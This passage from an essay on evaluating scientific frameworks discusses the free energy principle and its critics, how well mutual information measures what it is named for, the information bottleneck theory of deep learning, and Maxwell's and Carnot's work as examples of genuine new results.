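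The path version seems to be an improvement, since it reaches a similar conclusion from weaker premises. But more things satisfy weaker premises. Raja and colleagues had objected that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, replied that approximate, "soft" blankets become almost certain to exist as systems get larger. If so, we learn hardly anything about brains by finding one there. Beck and Ramstead similarly say that a blanket shows only one possible way to divide a system into two interacting parts.

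Their own project takes the idea further, with an algorithm that searches data for blankets instead of assuming where they are. It correctly labelled the parts of a burning fuse, a simulated cell and the row of swinging balls known as Newton's cradle. People can test such an algorithm because its answers can be wrong.

### A modelling method, or a claim about brains?

Reifying a model means treating one of its features as a feature of the thing modelled. Critics say that Friston's supporters do this with both blankets and inference. Bruineberg and colleagues, for example, distinguish a blanket in a scientist's statistical model from a blanket that is supposed to be a real boundary in nature. They argue that even if the blanket in the model is useful, this is no evidence for a real boundary.

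Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replied that these are the same mathematical object in different settings, just as the number 1 belongs to both the whole numbers and the real numbers. Ramstead also recommended instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are useful fictions. But the comparison with numbers doesn't answer the critics' main worry, which was about evidence, because a concept that keeps its definition in a new setting can still need new evidence that it applies there.

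In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) developed the instrumentalist defence. They treat the principle as a method for modelling systems as if they inferred the causes of what happens to them, whether or not the systems literally do so. In their view, trying to falsify the principle would be like trying to falsify calculus, and experiments can refute only particular models that people build with it. They add that, in practice, the results depend mostly on which model is chosen.

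This is a good answer to the charge of reification, as long as an author keeps to "as if" throughout. But supporters who give this answer can't also count successful models as evidence for the principle, just as an accurate tide table isn't evidence for calculus. Not all supporters give it. Robertson and colleagues argue that some of the models, such as those of eye movements, may be approximately true descriptions of what goes on. Readers therefore have to work out which position each paper's conclusions depend on.

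Byrnes, a physicist by training, shows how the vocabulary can mislead even careful people. A thermostat switches on a heater when a room gets too cold. In the language of active inference, Friston's account of action, the thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and makes its prediction come true. If two thermostats are connected to one heater so that it runs only when both call for heat, an engineer can easily work out what will happen by thinking about switches, but working it out from predictions is awkward. A supercomputer that forecasts the weather makes predictions in the ordinary sense. If the thermostat "predicts" too, the word no longer identifies an ability that brains have and thermostats lack.

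Byrnes also points out that a brain can learn what it should have predicted after a prediction fails, but not which action would have been best after an action goes badly. The free energy principle uses a single equation for revising beliefs and changing the world, but the brain probably needs at least partly different algorithms for the two. This is a plausible example of how a framework's notation can mislead by making things that work differently look alike.

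### The dark room, and whether anything could count against the principle

The dark-room problem is the objection that if animals minimise surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen to them. The usual answer is that surprise depends on the animal's model. A fish out of water is in a surprising state even if it lies still, because fish are rarely out of water. Likewise, if an animal's model gives a probability of 0.01 to sitting hungry in the dark, doing so has a surprise of 4.6 nats, and leaving to find food reduces it.

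That answer is correct, but it makes the framework's predictions depend entirely on the model. A bat that spends its day in a cave also minimises surprise if its model predicts that it will be in a cave. When researchers infer the model from the behaviour, every behaviour minimises surprise. Samara (2026), in *Predict this*, cites Sun and Firestone, who used the dark room in 2020 to show how permissive the idea becomes without further constraints.

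The harshest critics think this settles the matter. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a preprint, calls the principle unscientific on the grounds that its users count every outcome in its favour, and urges neuroscientists to abandon it. Friston and colleagues accept part of this criticism. In their 2022 exposition, they call the principle "(almost) tautological" and say that as mathematics it can't be falsified, but add that a researcher who commits to a specific generative model commits to a falsifiable theory. Supporters can also point out that an unfalsifiable theorem may still be fruitful, as several in physics have been.

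Byrnes suggests testing any claim that the principle implies some fact about organisms by imagining the simplest thing that satisfies the premises but lacks the claimed property. Some authors write, for instance, that an agent learns a model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. But an organism in a perfectly uniform environment could maintain itself without learning anything, and the principle would still apply to it. So learning is an extra assumption about a particular organism, and it needs its own evidence.

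The preprint goes too far in saying that the framework has never led to a novel, testable prediction about the brain. The more specific theories that researchers connect to the framework help show why.

### The theories that experiments can test

A process theory describes the mechanism by which a system works. Predictive coding, the best-known one in this field, holds that higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower areas, which send back only the part of the signal that the predictions missed. *The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026) assigns the predictions mainly to cells in the deep layers of the cortex and the errors to cells in the superficial layers. This is an empirical claim, and recordings that found these signals mainly in other layers could refute it.

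Predictive coding also doesn't depend on the free energy principle. Friston and Parr trace it to a 1955 method of compressing data, and credit David Mumford with a remarkably similar proposal about cortical layers in the 1990s. They describe it as a special case of the principle, but evidence for the special case is not automatically evidence for the general statement. They also list anatomical and physiological findings that predictive coding helps explain, such as the different rhythms in signals going up and down. The list is useful, but rival theories might explain the same findings.

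In active inference, an animal can also reduce a prediction error by moving until its senses match the prediction, much as a reflex corrects the length of a muscle. For planning, the theory uses a different quantity, expected free energy, which averages over observations that haven't happened yet. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) points out that this quantity, unlike variational free energy, is not an upper limit on surprise. The rabbit calculation above therefore doesn't justify minimising it, and the planning theory needs separate support.

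Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, including Friston, ran perhaps the most impressive experiment so far, reported in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023). They grew neurons from rat embryos in dishes with 64 electrodes and used 32 of them for stimulation. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random. Half of the stimulating electrodes followed source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 with a probability of 25%, and the other half did the reverse. The task resembled separating two voices at a party. Over the course of 100 sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2.

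Isomura and colleagues stated their bridging assumptions clearly:

- Firing encodes the current belief about the sources.
- The strengths of the connections encode beliefs about how the sources are mixed.
- The firing threshold encodes the prior probability that a source is on.

Learning suffered in simulations when the prior was 0.2 or 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5. It also suffered in the dishes when one drug made the neurons less excitable and when another made them more excitable. Many theories would lead us to expect that, so the drug results are fairly weak evidence.

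The forecasts are much better evidence because they could easily have been wrong. Using only data from the first ten sessions, the team predicted how the connections would change over the remaining ninety, and the error stayed below 4%. They also report predicting more than 80% of the neurons' responses in the last session.

The experiment is good evidence for the model and its learning rule in these dishes, but it is less clear whether it supports the free energy description itself. The team modelled each dish as a simple one-layer network with a particular learning rule. They had shown earlier that any network of this kind can be described as minimising free energy if its activity and learning minimise the same cost function. The learning rule would therefore make the same forecasts without any mention of free energy. The team also estimated the connection strengths by fitting that same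 network model to the recordings. Separate evidence for the free energy description would require showing that a rival learning rule that doesn't fit the description fails to forecast what this one forecasts correctly.

Evidence from whole brains and behaviour is weaker. Hodson, Mehta and Smith reviewed the studies of predictive coding and active inference in 2024. Samara cites their review and another as showing that support is mixed, partly because researchers leave key concepts so vague that their claims are hard to falsify.

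### Five commitments to ask for

Samara's own contribution is a checklist for papers that use the vocabulary of predictive processing, the family of theories that includes predictive coding and active inference. It is meant for studies that state their explanation in words, without a full mathematical model. Samara illustrates it with anxiety and interoception, the sensing of one's heartbeat, breathing and other internal bodily states.

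Suppose that anxious people do worse than others at a task about their heartbeat. One explanation is that they hold overly confident expectations of bodily threat, which hardly change when the evidence does. Another is that their brains give too little weight to signals from the body, so errors barely register. Both use the concept of precision, which is the confidence attached to an expectation or a signal, and either could accommodate the result after the fact. They come apart only when the researchers commit themselves in advance:

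| What the authors must state | Overconfident expectations | Underweighted signals |
|---|---|---|
| What is predicted, and over what period | A bodily state related to threat | The timing of heartbeats |
| What measurement stands for the error, and which way it should go | Slow updating after a violated expectation | Weak error signals |
| Which kind of uncertainty matters | Precision of expectations, too high | Precision of bodily signals, too low |
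| How the error gets reduced | By updating, which rigid expectations limit | By error signals passed upwards, which are impaired |
| What result would favour this account over a rival | Changing expectations has the larger effect | Changing signal quality has the larger effect |

Samara thinks the last row matters most because it identifies an observation that would favor one account over its rival. The rival can also come from outside the framework. Some psychologists, for example, attribute anxiety to a habit of attending to threats, which should bias people's responses even if the precision of bodily signals stays the same.

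Samara's example of how to do this is a study of hearing by Tabas and von Kriegstein. People can expect a sound because it has been repeating or because somebody has told them the rule behind the sequence. The researchers set these two sources of expectation against each other to test whether responses in the auditory pathway followed the repetition, the rule or both. Brain scans suggested that the responses followed both.

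With small changes of wording, the rows of the table work for any framework. The third row matters most when a framework's central quantity is flexible. Precision can belong to expectations, signals or plans, and an author who chooses among them after seeing the data can defend almost any prediction. Researchers can do the same by refitting a mathematical model to every new result. A model gives the framework much stronger support if it keeps its settings from one task to the next and still does better than its rivals.

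Filling in all five rows doesn't guarantee a strong test. Samara suggests that if a paper leaves some rows blank, reviewers should treat its use of the framework as an interpretation of the results, not as an explanation of how they came about.

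## Checking that the formal quantity measures the right thing

When an author calls a formula "information" or "belief", readers expect it to behave like the thing they already know by that name, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it will. A correct theorem about the formula can become false when restated in ordinary words, so researchers also need to check that the formula fits its name.

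John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, argues that people can often find a formula that measures the concept it is named after, and that they make a mistake when they settle for an ad hoc one. One of his examples is the measurement of information.

### Two measures of information

Suppose somebody in the early twentieth century wants to measure how much information one variable contains about another. The correlation coefficient, which Karl Pearson had popularized, is an obvious candidate. It measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is easy to calculate, and is zero when the variables are independent and one when they are equal.

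Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be X². Anyone who knows X also knows Y. But X and XY (which is X³) both average zero, so the correlation is zero, which by this measure would mean that X contains no information about Y.

The two sensible properties couldn't prevent this, because many other formulas have them. For instance, the squared correlation between e^X and e^Y is also zero for independent variables and one for equal ones, but in this example it is about 0.07. The original argument gives no reason to prefer either formula, so the choice is ad hoc.

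Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a better measure in 1948. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. In the example, Y is 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, so its entropy is 0.918 bits. The mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about the other:

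I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Knowing X leaves no uncertainty about Y, so the mutual information is the full 0.918 bits. Calculating it from X gives the same answer. Before Y is known, the uncertainty about X is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If Y is 0, X must be 0, but if Y is 1, X could be −1 or 1, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Y is 1 two-thirds of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.667 bits, and 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918.

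The choice of measure matters if somebody relies on it. In *Why Agent Foundations*, Wentworth imagines engineers whose secure equipment leaks a radio signal. They make sure the signal has zero correlation with what happens inside, but an eavesdropper still recovers the secrets using more complicated statistics. If the mutual information between the two were zero, no analysis of the signal could reveal anything about what happens inside.

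### Why Shannon's formula has no close rivals

Shannon showed that entropy is the only measure of uncertainty that meets three requirements:

- Small changes in the probabilities change it only slightly.
- With equally likely outcomes, it grows with the number of outcomes.
- If someone learns the outcome in two steps, the total uncertainty is that of the first step plus the average uncertainty that remains for the second.

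The proof starts with A(n), the uncertainty about n equally likely outcomes. Choosing among eight outcomes amounts to choosing between two outcomes three times, so A(8) = 3A(2), and in general A(sᵐ) = mA(s). Since A(n) must also increase with n, it must equal K log n for some positive constant K.

The third requirement then takes care of unequal probabilities. Someone can learn X in the example by first learning Y and then, two-thirds of the time, learning whether X is −1 or 1. Therefore

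A(3) = H(⅓, ⅔) + ⅔A(2),

and H(⅓, ⅔) = K(log 3 − ⅔ log 2), which is 0.918 when K is chosen to give bits. The same step yields −KΣp log p for any probabilities that are fractions, and the first requirement extends it to the rest. Only K remains free, and it just sets the unit, as when we choose between metres and feet.

This gives us a reason to trust the measure in new cases. If our idea of uncertainty has the three properties, only one formula fits it, so any further property we expect must either hold for that formula or be a mistake on our part. With squared correlation, we could also have chosen the wrong formula from a large set.

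The argument is only as good as its requirements. Shannon said that his theory did not need these requirements, and that the real justification for his definitions lay in their implications. One implication is that mutual information equals the average number of bits per message that a sender can save over many messages when the receiver already knows the other variable.

### Several uses before one definition

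Most concepts in a young field don't come with a clear list of requirements. Wentworth advises formalising the concept separately for at least three uses, as different from one another as possible, before looking for a definition that covers them all. He compares this to finding a point on a map by taking bearings from several places. A researcher who works on one use and plans to address the others later is not following the procedure.

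Mutual information would have passed this check. It measures how much knowing one thing shortens, on average, the message needed to describe another. A secret is safe from any eavesdropper only if the mutual information between the secret and what the eavesdropper intercepts is zero. Gambling is less obviously related to message length, but in 1956 John Kelly at Bell Labs considered a gambler who gets a tip before every race. He showed that the tip can increase the long-run growth rate of the gambler's money by exactly the mutual information between the tip and the winner, counted in doublings per race.

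A formula can also look arbitrary until somebody finds the use that requires it. Variance averages the squared distances from the mean, and students reasonably ask why it doesn't average the plain distances. One answer is that the variance of a sum of independent variables equals the sum of their variances. One die has a variance of 2.92, and the total of two dice has a variance of 5.83. The average plain distance is 1.5 for one die and 1.94 for the total of two, and no general rule gives the second number from the first. According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent variables with the same distribution usually approaches a bell curve, and the variance of each variable determines the curve's width.

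One objection is that a concept, such as uncertainty, may have no single right measure. Suppose a password is "123456" half the time and otherwise one of 2⁴⁰ equally likely strings. Its entropy is 21 bits, which sounds fairly secure, yet an attacker's first guess succeeds half the time. A security engineer would do better with a measure based only on the most likely password.

Wentworth replied that the arguments for a definition need not lead to one formula. The equation x² + y² + z² = 1 has infinitely many solutions, but it specifies a sphere completely. If a concept covers a whole set of measures, the definition should specify that set. The definition becomes ad hoc when someone wants a particular circle on the sphere and picks one for no reason. This is a fair answer, but anyone who then uses one member of the set must say which purpose it serves.

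Another objection, raised in the comments on *Why Agent Foundations*, is that nobody can confirm from a finite sample that mutual information is zero. If two fair, unconnected coins both land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information estimated from those flips is 0.918 bits. Wentworth answered that a measure that is nearly right everywhere does little harm, and that the serious failures come from measures that stop being even roughly right in new conditions. He added that engineers can design a system to have almost no leakage even if calculating the leakage of an arbitrary system is hard. The critic was not persuaded, since people know physical systems only from samples. Both have a point, because a well-chosen quantity can still be very hard to estimate, and researchers may then measure something else under the same name, as happened in the study of neural networks.

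### The information bottleneck

In the simplest neural networks, each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs from the previous layer of units, then applies a fixed function called the activation function. Two common choices are tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

A network generalises if it does well on examples that it did not see in training. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed to explain this with a method that Naftali Tishby had helped invent in the 1990s. Let X be the input, Y the correct label and T the outputs of one layer. A good layer should minimise

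I(X;T) − βI(T;Y),

where β sets how much information about the label is worth compared with a shorter description of the input. A layer that helps to recognise dogs should keep the shape of the ears and discard the wallpaper behind them.

They also argued that compression is necessary for generalisation. A known bound on the error from learning with n examples is proportional to K/√n, where K is roughly 2 to the power of I(X;T). Each extra bit that a layer keeps about the input doubles K, so it takes four times as many examples to get the same guarantee. But this is a worst-case bound, so a network that doesn't compress lacks this guarantee but may still generalise well.

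In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) then looked at what happens during training. They trained 50 small tanh networks, each from a different random starting point, to sort the 4,096 possible patterns of twelve binary digits into two classes. To estimate the mutual information, they divided each unit's output range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each output fell into.

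The networks seemed to go through two phases. In the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the label. Over the next thousands of passes, they slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby suggested that this loss happens because, once the network makes few errors, the corrections to its weights become mostly noise, and the weights drift at random in a way that erases irrelevant detail. They wrote that these findings could explain the success of deep learning if they held for networks in general.

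The theory was appealing because it applied one well-founded quantity to every layer of every network and gave a reason for something that engineers had observed but couldn't explain. One result from the same experiments fitted the theory less well. When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase removed information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed most of the overfitting, in which the networks learned chance features of their few examples, to this compression.

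### Twelve bits before and after training

The difficulty is that the mutual information between the input and a layer of such a network cannot change.

With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the entropy of X is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits. Once the network's weights are fixed, each input always produces the same outputs. If every input produces different outputs, even if they differ only in the tenth decimal place, then the outputs identify the input and H(X|T) is zero. The mutual information is therefore 12 bits. Because the tanh curve never becomes completely flat, this holds for almost any weights, whether the network is trained or not. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information is infinite.

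The changes came from the bins, which are part of the analysis and are never used by the network. Suppose a single unit receives four equally likely inputs and, early in training, outputs −0.7, −0.25, 0.3 and 0.8. These fall into four different bins, so the measured information is 2 bits. Later the outputs are −0.99, −0.98, 0.98 and 0.99. These fall into only two bins, so the measured information drops to 1 bit, even though the four outputs still differ and the true value is still 2 bits.

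*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed this on the original network. As the bins got smaller, the curves flattened and approached 12 bits throughout training.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had seen part of the problem. They wrote that shuffling the input patterns doesn't change mutual information, so it can't be used to distinguish a simple rule from a very complicated one, and they proposed adding noise to fix this. Adding noise does make the quantity meaningful, but researchers then have to justify the amount they add, because it becomes part of the definition.

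### What the experiments had measured

In 2018, Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiments with different activation functions and ways of binning. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports their main result as being that tanh networks compressed in every layer, whereas ReLU networks did not compress and still generalised well. The difference in compression probably arises because training pushes tanh outputs towards −1 and 1, where many share a bin, while ReLU outputs can keep growing.

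Goldfeld and colleagues found that the compression detected by the bins was the clustering of inputs that belong to the same class. They added a little random noise to every unit, in the networks themselves as well as in the analysis, so that mutual information could actually rise and fall. In their simplest case, one tanh unit had to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. During training, the outputs for the first three inputs spread apart and then moved together again. If the noise made neighbouring outputs completely indistinguishable, the information would fall from 2 bits to 1.5 when two of them merged, and to 0.81 when the third joined.

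When Goldfeld and colleagues used much more noise with the same unit, the three outputs were indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rose as the two classes separated. Whether training "compresses" this unit therefore depends on the noise level, which the researcher chooses.

They also tested the link with generalisation, using a noisy version of the original tanh network. The network compressed, and it classified 97% of the test examples correctly. When they added a constraint on the weights that prevented tight clusters, the compression disappeared and accuracy was 98%. In the network that compressed, the error on test data started to rise late in training, while two of its layers were still compressing. One small network isn't conclusive evidence, but the result is the opposite of what we would expect if compression caused generalisation.

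Defenders of the theory reasonably reply that compression does appear outside tanh networks. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported it with estimators that adjust to the range of the outputs. Schwartz-Ziv's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), cites other teams that found it in ReLU networks and in large image classifiers. Goldfeld and colleagues also built a tiny example that compresses with a variant of ReLU, so Saxe's explanation was too narrow. These findings show that clustering is common, but they don't support the claim about mutual information in ordinary networks without noise, where the quantity still cannot fall.

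Binning also becomes useless in larger networks. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and gave each unit only two bins. A layer of 128 units then has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, so the 10,000 images rarely shared one. As a result, the estimate stayed near its maximum in every layer throughout training. The distances between the layers' outputs for different images did show clusters.

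### What survives in 2026

The information bottleneck's original explanation of generalisation has not held up well. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) lists the standing objections: estimates are inconsistent, compression depends on the activation function, and networks can generalise without compressing or compress without generalising. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list five bodies of work that they expect a theory to develop from, and the information bottleneck isn't among them.

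The information bottleneck is easier to defend as a training method, because the method can work whether or not ordinary training compresses anything. An engineer can add the bottleneck formula to what a network minimises, usually in a version with built-in noise that makes the quantity finite. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this for networks that first predict concepts a person can recognise and then use those concepts to predict the label. Even so, the paper introduces the idea with the two-phase account of training and treats that account as undisputed.

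Researchers also continue to study clustering, mostly with geometric measures. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reviews evidence that the outputs of later layers occupy fewer dimensions in both vision and language models, and that fewer dimensions in the last layers correlate with better generalisation. This is similar to what Tishby proposed, but it compares layers of a trained network, whereas the two phases describe changes during training. The correlation with generalisation could also have several causes.

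Others have changed the central quantity. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* rebuilds the framework around synergy, the information that several inputs provide only in combination. For example, if a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is independently up half the time, knowing one switch's position gives no information about the lamp, but knowing both gives one bit. The paper offers arguments and experiments suggesting that functions with more synergy generalise better. Since this is a new definition under an old name, it needs to be checked from the beginning, and the earlier version's successes are not evidence for it.

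### Tests to run on a definition

A few calculations on paper could have exposed most of these problems before anyone trained a network.

The easiest check is to try extreme cases. An analyst can compute the quantity for a trained layer, a layer with random weights and a layer that only encrypts its input. Mutual information with the input is 12 bits for all three, so it can't measure what training does to a layer. The analyst can then vary each setting they chose, such as bin width, to both extremes. If the main finding disappears, the setting is part of the quantity's definition, and authors should report it as such.

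The next check is whether changing the units or coordinates changes the estimate. In a ReLU network, we can multiply all the outputs of one layer by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing the network's answers. If four inputs give outputs of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the bins are 0.05 wide, all four share a bin and the estimate is 0 bits. After this rescaling, they fall into four different bins and the estimate is 2 bits.

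A definition can also ignore too much. Mutual information stays the same when we relabel the outputs in any one-to-one way, even one that scrambles them too thoroughly for the later layers to decode. A definition should ignore only the changes that make no difference to the concept. To apply this test, a researcher has to decide which changes those are, and often finds in doing so that the concept is unclear.

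Finally, the formal quantity can be tested on cases where the answer is intuitively clear. Someone guessing the height of a wall that is between 1 and 10 bricks high learns one bit from being told that the number is even, and one bit from being told that it is above five. The second bit is far more useful for choosing a ladder, so bits don't measure usefulness. Wentworth's explanation is that a wall's rough height affects many more things elsewhere in the world than its parity does, an idea related to his later work on natural latents.

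Encryption is another example. A well-encrypted message and its key together determine the original text, and so does the encrypted message alone if only one key and text could have produced it. Mutual information counts all of this information about the text, even if no computer could feasibly extract it. That overestimate is safe for an engineer guarding a secret, whereas correlation can miss a leak entirely. But it is a serious fault in a claim about what a network's later layers can use, since they may be unable to extract the information. An author should therefore say what the definition is for and which kind of error that purpose can tolerate.

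## Looking for results that nobody put in: electromagnetism, heat engines and vortex atoms

A framework can have correct theorems and a well-chosen central quantity and still contain nothing new. Its author may have started with ten known facts, found assumptions that imply all ten, and then presented those facts as results. A reader can check for new results by listing the facts and measurements used to build the framework, listing the results it produced, and crossing off whatever appears on both lists.

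A known result can still be one that nobody put into the theory. Physicists had measured the speed of light before James Clerk Maxwell calculated it from electrical measurements, but he hadn't used their figures, so his own could have come out quite different. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell used the word "consilience" for a similar situation, in which people arrive independently at the same cause for different kinds of phenomena. He took this as an argument that the cause is real.

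### A speed from electrical measurements

By the mid-nineteenth century, physicists had laws for the forces between electric charges and between currents. They also knew from Michael Faraday's experiments that a changing magnetic field produces a current in a nearby wire. They treated light as a separate subject. Faraday suggested in 1846 that light might be a disturbance travelling along magnetic lines of force, but most of his colleagues were sceptical. He had no data for calculating the speed of such a disturbance, so nobody could check his proposed unification.

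Maxwell supplied the missing calculation. In modern notation, take an electric field E and a magnetic field B in empty space, at right angles to each other and varying only in the direction x. Then

∂E/∂x = −∂B/∂t

∂B/∂x = −ε₀μ₀ ∂E/∂t.

The first equation is Faraday's law. The second contains Maxwell's own addition, that a changing electric field also produces a magnetic field. Differentiate the first equation with respect to x and the second with respect to t, then eliminate B:

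∂²E/∂x² = ε₀μ₀ ∂²E/∂t².

A pattern that keeps its shape while moving at speed v satisfies this equation only if ε₀μ₀v² = 1. The speed is therefore

v = 1/√(ε₀μ₀).

Neither constant has an obvious connection to light. Physicists can get ε₀ from the force between two charges at rest and μ₀ from the force between two current-carrying wires. The modern values are 8.854 × 10⁻¹² and 1.257 × 10⁻⁶ in SI units, which makes v about 2.998 × 10⁸ metres per second.

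Maxwell relied on an experiment by Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch. They charged a condenser, a device that stores charge, and worked out how much charge it held in units based on the force between charges. They then discharged it through a galvanometer, which measured the same charge in units based on the magnetic effect of a current. The ratio of the two units is the speed v. Maxwell, in *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865), set their result beside three values for the speed of light:

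| How the speed was obtained | Kilometres per second |
|---|---|
| Electrical experiment, Weber and Kohlrausch | 310,740 |
| Light, Fizeau | 314,858 |
| Light, Foucault | 298,000 |
| Light, from the apparent shift of stars as the Earth moves | 308,000 |

The electrical value is within about 4% of every optical value, and the optical values differ from each other by up to 6%, so the agreement was as close as the measurements of the time allowed. Maxwell remarked that the electrical experimenters had used light only "to see the instruments", and that Foucault had used no electricity or magnetism.

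The same equations also implied that the waves vibrate at right angles to their direction of travel, as light does. Good conductors had to absorb the waves quickly, which is consistent with metals being opaque. The equations also linked a transparent material's electrical properties to how strongly it bends light.

Maxwell had first obtained the speed in 1861 from a strange mechanical model, described in Longair's (2015) *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*. In the model, rotating vortices filled all of space, with small idle wheels between them to stop them rubbing against each other. In an insulator the wheels could move slightly out of place and spring back, which gave Maxwell the idea for his extra term. He called the arrangement awkward and said he wasn't proposing that it existed in nature. In 1865 he left the wheels out and the equations still led to the same speed, so the result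 didn't depend on them.

Maxwell also tried to treat gravity in the 1865 paper, but stopped when he found that the medium would need properties he couldn't understand. He died in 1879, before anybody had deliberately produced electromagnetic waves. Heinrich Hertz did so with electric sparks in the late 1880s, and measured their wavelength by reflecting them from a metal sheet. Longair reports a frequency of about a billion cycles per second and a wavelength of about 30 centimetres, and multiplying the two gives a speed of 300,000 kilometres per second. Hertz also bent the waves with a prism of pitch that weighed about 600 kilograms.

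### Does unifying light and electricity explain them?

In *Unifying Scientific Theories* (2000), the philosopher Margaret Morrison argues that whatever lets a theory unify phenomena is usually not what explains how or why they happen. She thinks people conflate unification with explanation when they say, as most would, that Maxwell explained what light is. Maxwell's equations cover both light and electromagnetism, but they don't describe a mechanism by which space could carry a wave. His earlier model included one, which he later removed. He still believed in an ether, a medium filling all of space, but thought there was too little evidence to choose between the available accounts of how it worked.

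Morrison also distinguishes two kinds of unity, according to *Critical Discussion of Unifying Scientific Theories* (2001), a review of her book. In reductive unity, two things turn out to be of the same kind, as with light and electromagnetic waves. In synthetic unity, one set of laws covers two things that remain distinct. Electric and magnetic fields were still distinct in Maxwell's theory, although each could produce the other. Einstein merged them in 1905 by showing that the split between electric and magnetic depends on how the observer is moving.

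The historical record gives Morrison some support. In her chapter on the case, *Maxwell's Unification of Electromagnetism and Optics*, she points out that even Maxwell and his supporters didn't offer the theory's unifying power as evidence for it. Continental physicists took about 15 years after Maxwell's 1873 *Treatise* to accept the theory.

Her critics mostly object to her idea of explanation. The reviewer accuses her of switching between two meanings of the word. Friedman, whose account she attacks, defined explanation through unification, whereas she seems to count only mechanisms as explanations, so their views don't really contradict each other. The reviewer adds that nobody thought unification was enough to get a theory accepted. It could still help decide between two otherwise equally good theories, and nothing in the Maxwell case counts against that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia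 of Philosophy's *Notes to The Unity of Science*, Morrison also uses "mechanism" both for the mathematical device that joins two theories and for the causal process that provides the explanation.

Plutynski (2005), in *Explanatory Unification and the Early Synthesis*, argues that mathematics can explain something without describing a mechanism. In a very small population, chance changes gene frequencies more than natural selection does, for the same reason that ten flips seldom reveal that a coin is slightly biased. This explains why population size must matter to evolution, although it doesn't describe what happened in any particular population.

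One of Morrison's cases was genetics. Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright agreed on the mathematics that combined Darwin's selection with Mendel's inheritance, but Fisher thought selection accounted for most adaptation, while Wright thought isolation and chance were also essential. Plutynski replies that the two men were asking different questions.

Plutynski is probably right that Morrison's standard is too strict, since by that standard even Newton didn't explain the orbits of the planets. But Fisher and Wright shared their equations and still disagreed about what mattered most in nature, which is a useful warning to anyone who hopes that a common formalism will end a field's disputes. The agreement between the wave speed Maxwell calculated and the speed of light, by contrast, is good evidence for his equations whether or not we call them an explanation.

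### A correct limit from a wrong theory of heat

Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, published *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* in 1824. He wanted to know how much work an engine could get out of a given amount of heat, and whether air or alcohol vapour might do better than steam. He based the book on the common view that heat is a fluid, called caloric, that cannot be created or destroyed. On this view, caloric drives a steam engine by falling from the hot boiler to the cold condenser, as water drives a mill by falling, and none of it is used up.

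This is wrong, because an engine turns some of the heat into work, so less reaches the condenser than left the boiler. Yet Carnot's main conclusion is still in textbooks. He considered a reversible engine, an ideal one that can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the condenser up to the boiler. Suppose it gets 300 joules of work from 900 joules of heat, and somebody invents a better engine that gets 350 joules from the same heat. The better engine could use 300 of its joules to run the reversible one backwards, returning all 900 joules of heat to the boiler and leaving 50 joules of work to spare. As Carnot saw it, all the caloric would be back where it started, and the extra work would have come from nothing. Since he thought perpetual motion impossible, he concluded that no engine can do better than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures. All reversible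 engines working between those temperatures must therefore do equally well, whatever substance they use.

Experiments in the 1840s showed that heat and work can turn into each other, which invalidated one step of this argument. The better engine would release 550 joules into the condenser and the reversed one would take out 600, so the 50 joules of extra work would come from heat in the condenser. That wouldn't violate the conservation of energy. Around 1850, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, repaired the argument with a new premise, the second law of thermodynamics. In Kelvin's version, no engine can run in a cycle whose only effect is to take heat from a body at a single temperature and turn it into work. This rules out the same pair of engines that Carnot had ruled out, so his conclusion holds without the assumption that heat is a fluid.

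Carnot had no formula for the limit that applied to all temperatures. Kelvin, who had studied Carnot's work, developed the absolute temperature scale, on which the greatest possible efficiency is

η = 1 − T_c/T_h,

where T_h is the temperature of the boiler and T_c that of the condenser. If they are at 450 and 300 kelvin, the limit is one third, or 300 joules of work from 900 joules of heat.

Carnot's theory also led to a discovery while physicists still based it on caloric. Water expands as it freezes, so freezing water can lift a weight. If it always froze at zero degrees, however heavy the weight, an engine could do work this way without any temperature difference, which Carnot's limit forbids. In 1849 Kelvin's brother James concluded that pressure must lower the freezing point, and calculated a drop of about 0.0075 degrees Celsius per atmosphere. Kelvin soon measured the effect and found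 close agreement.

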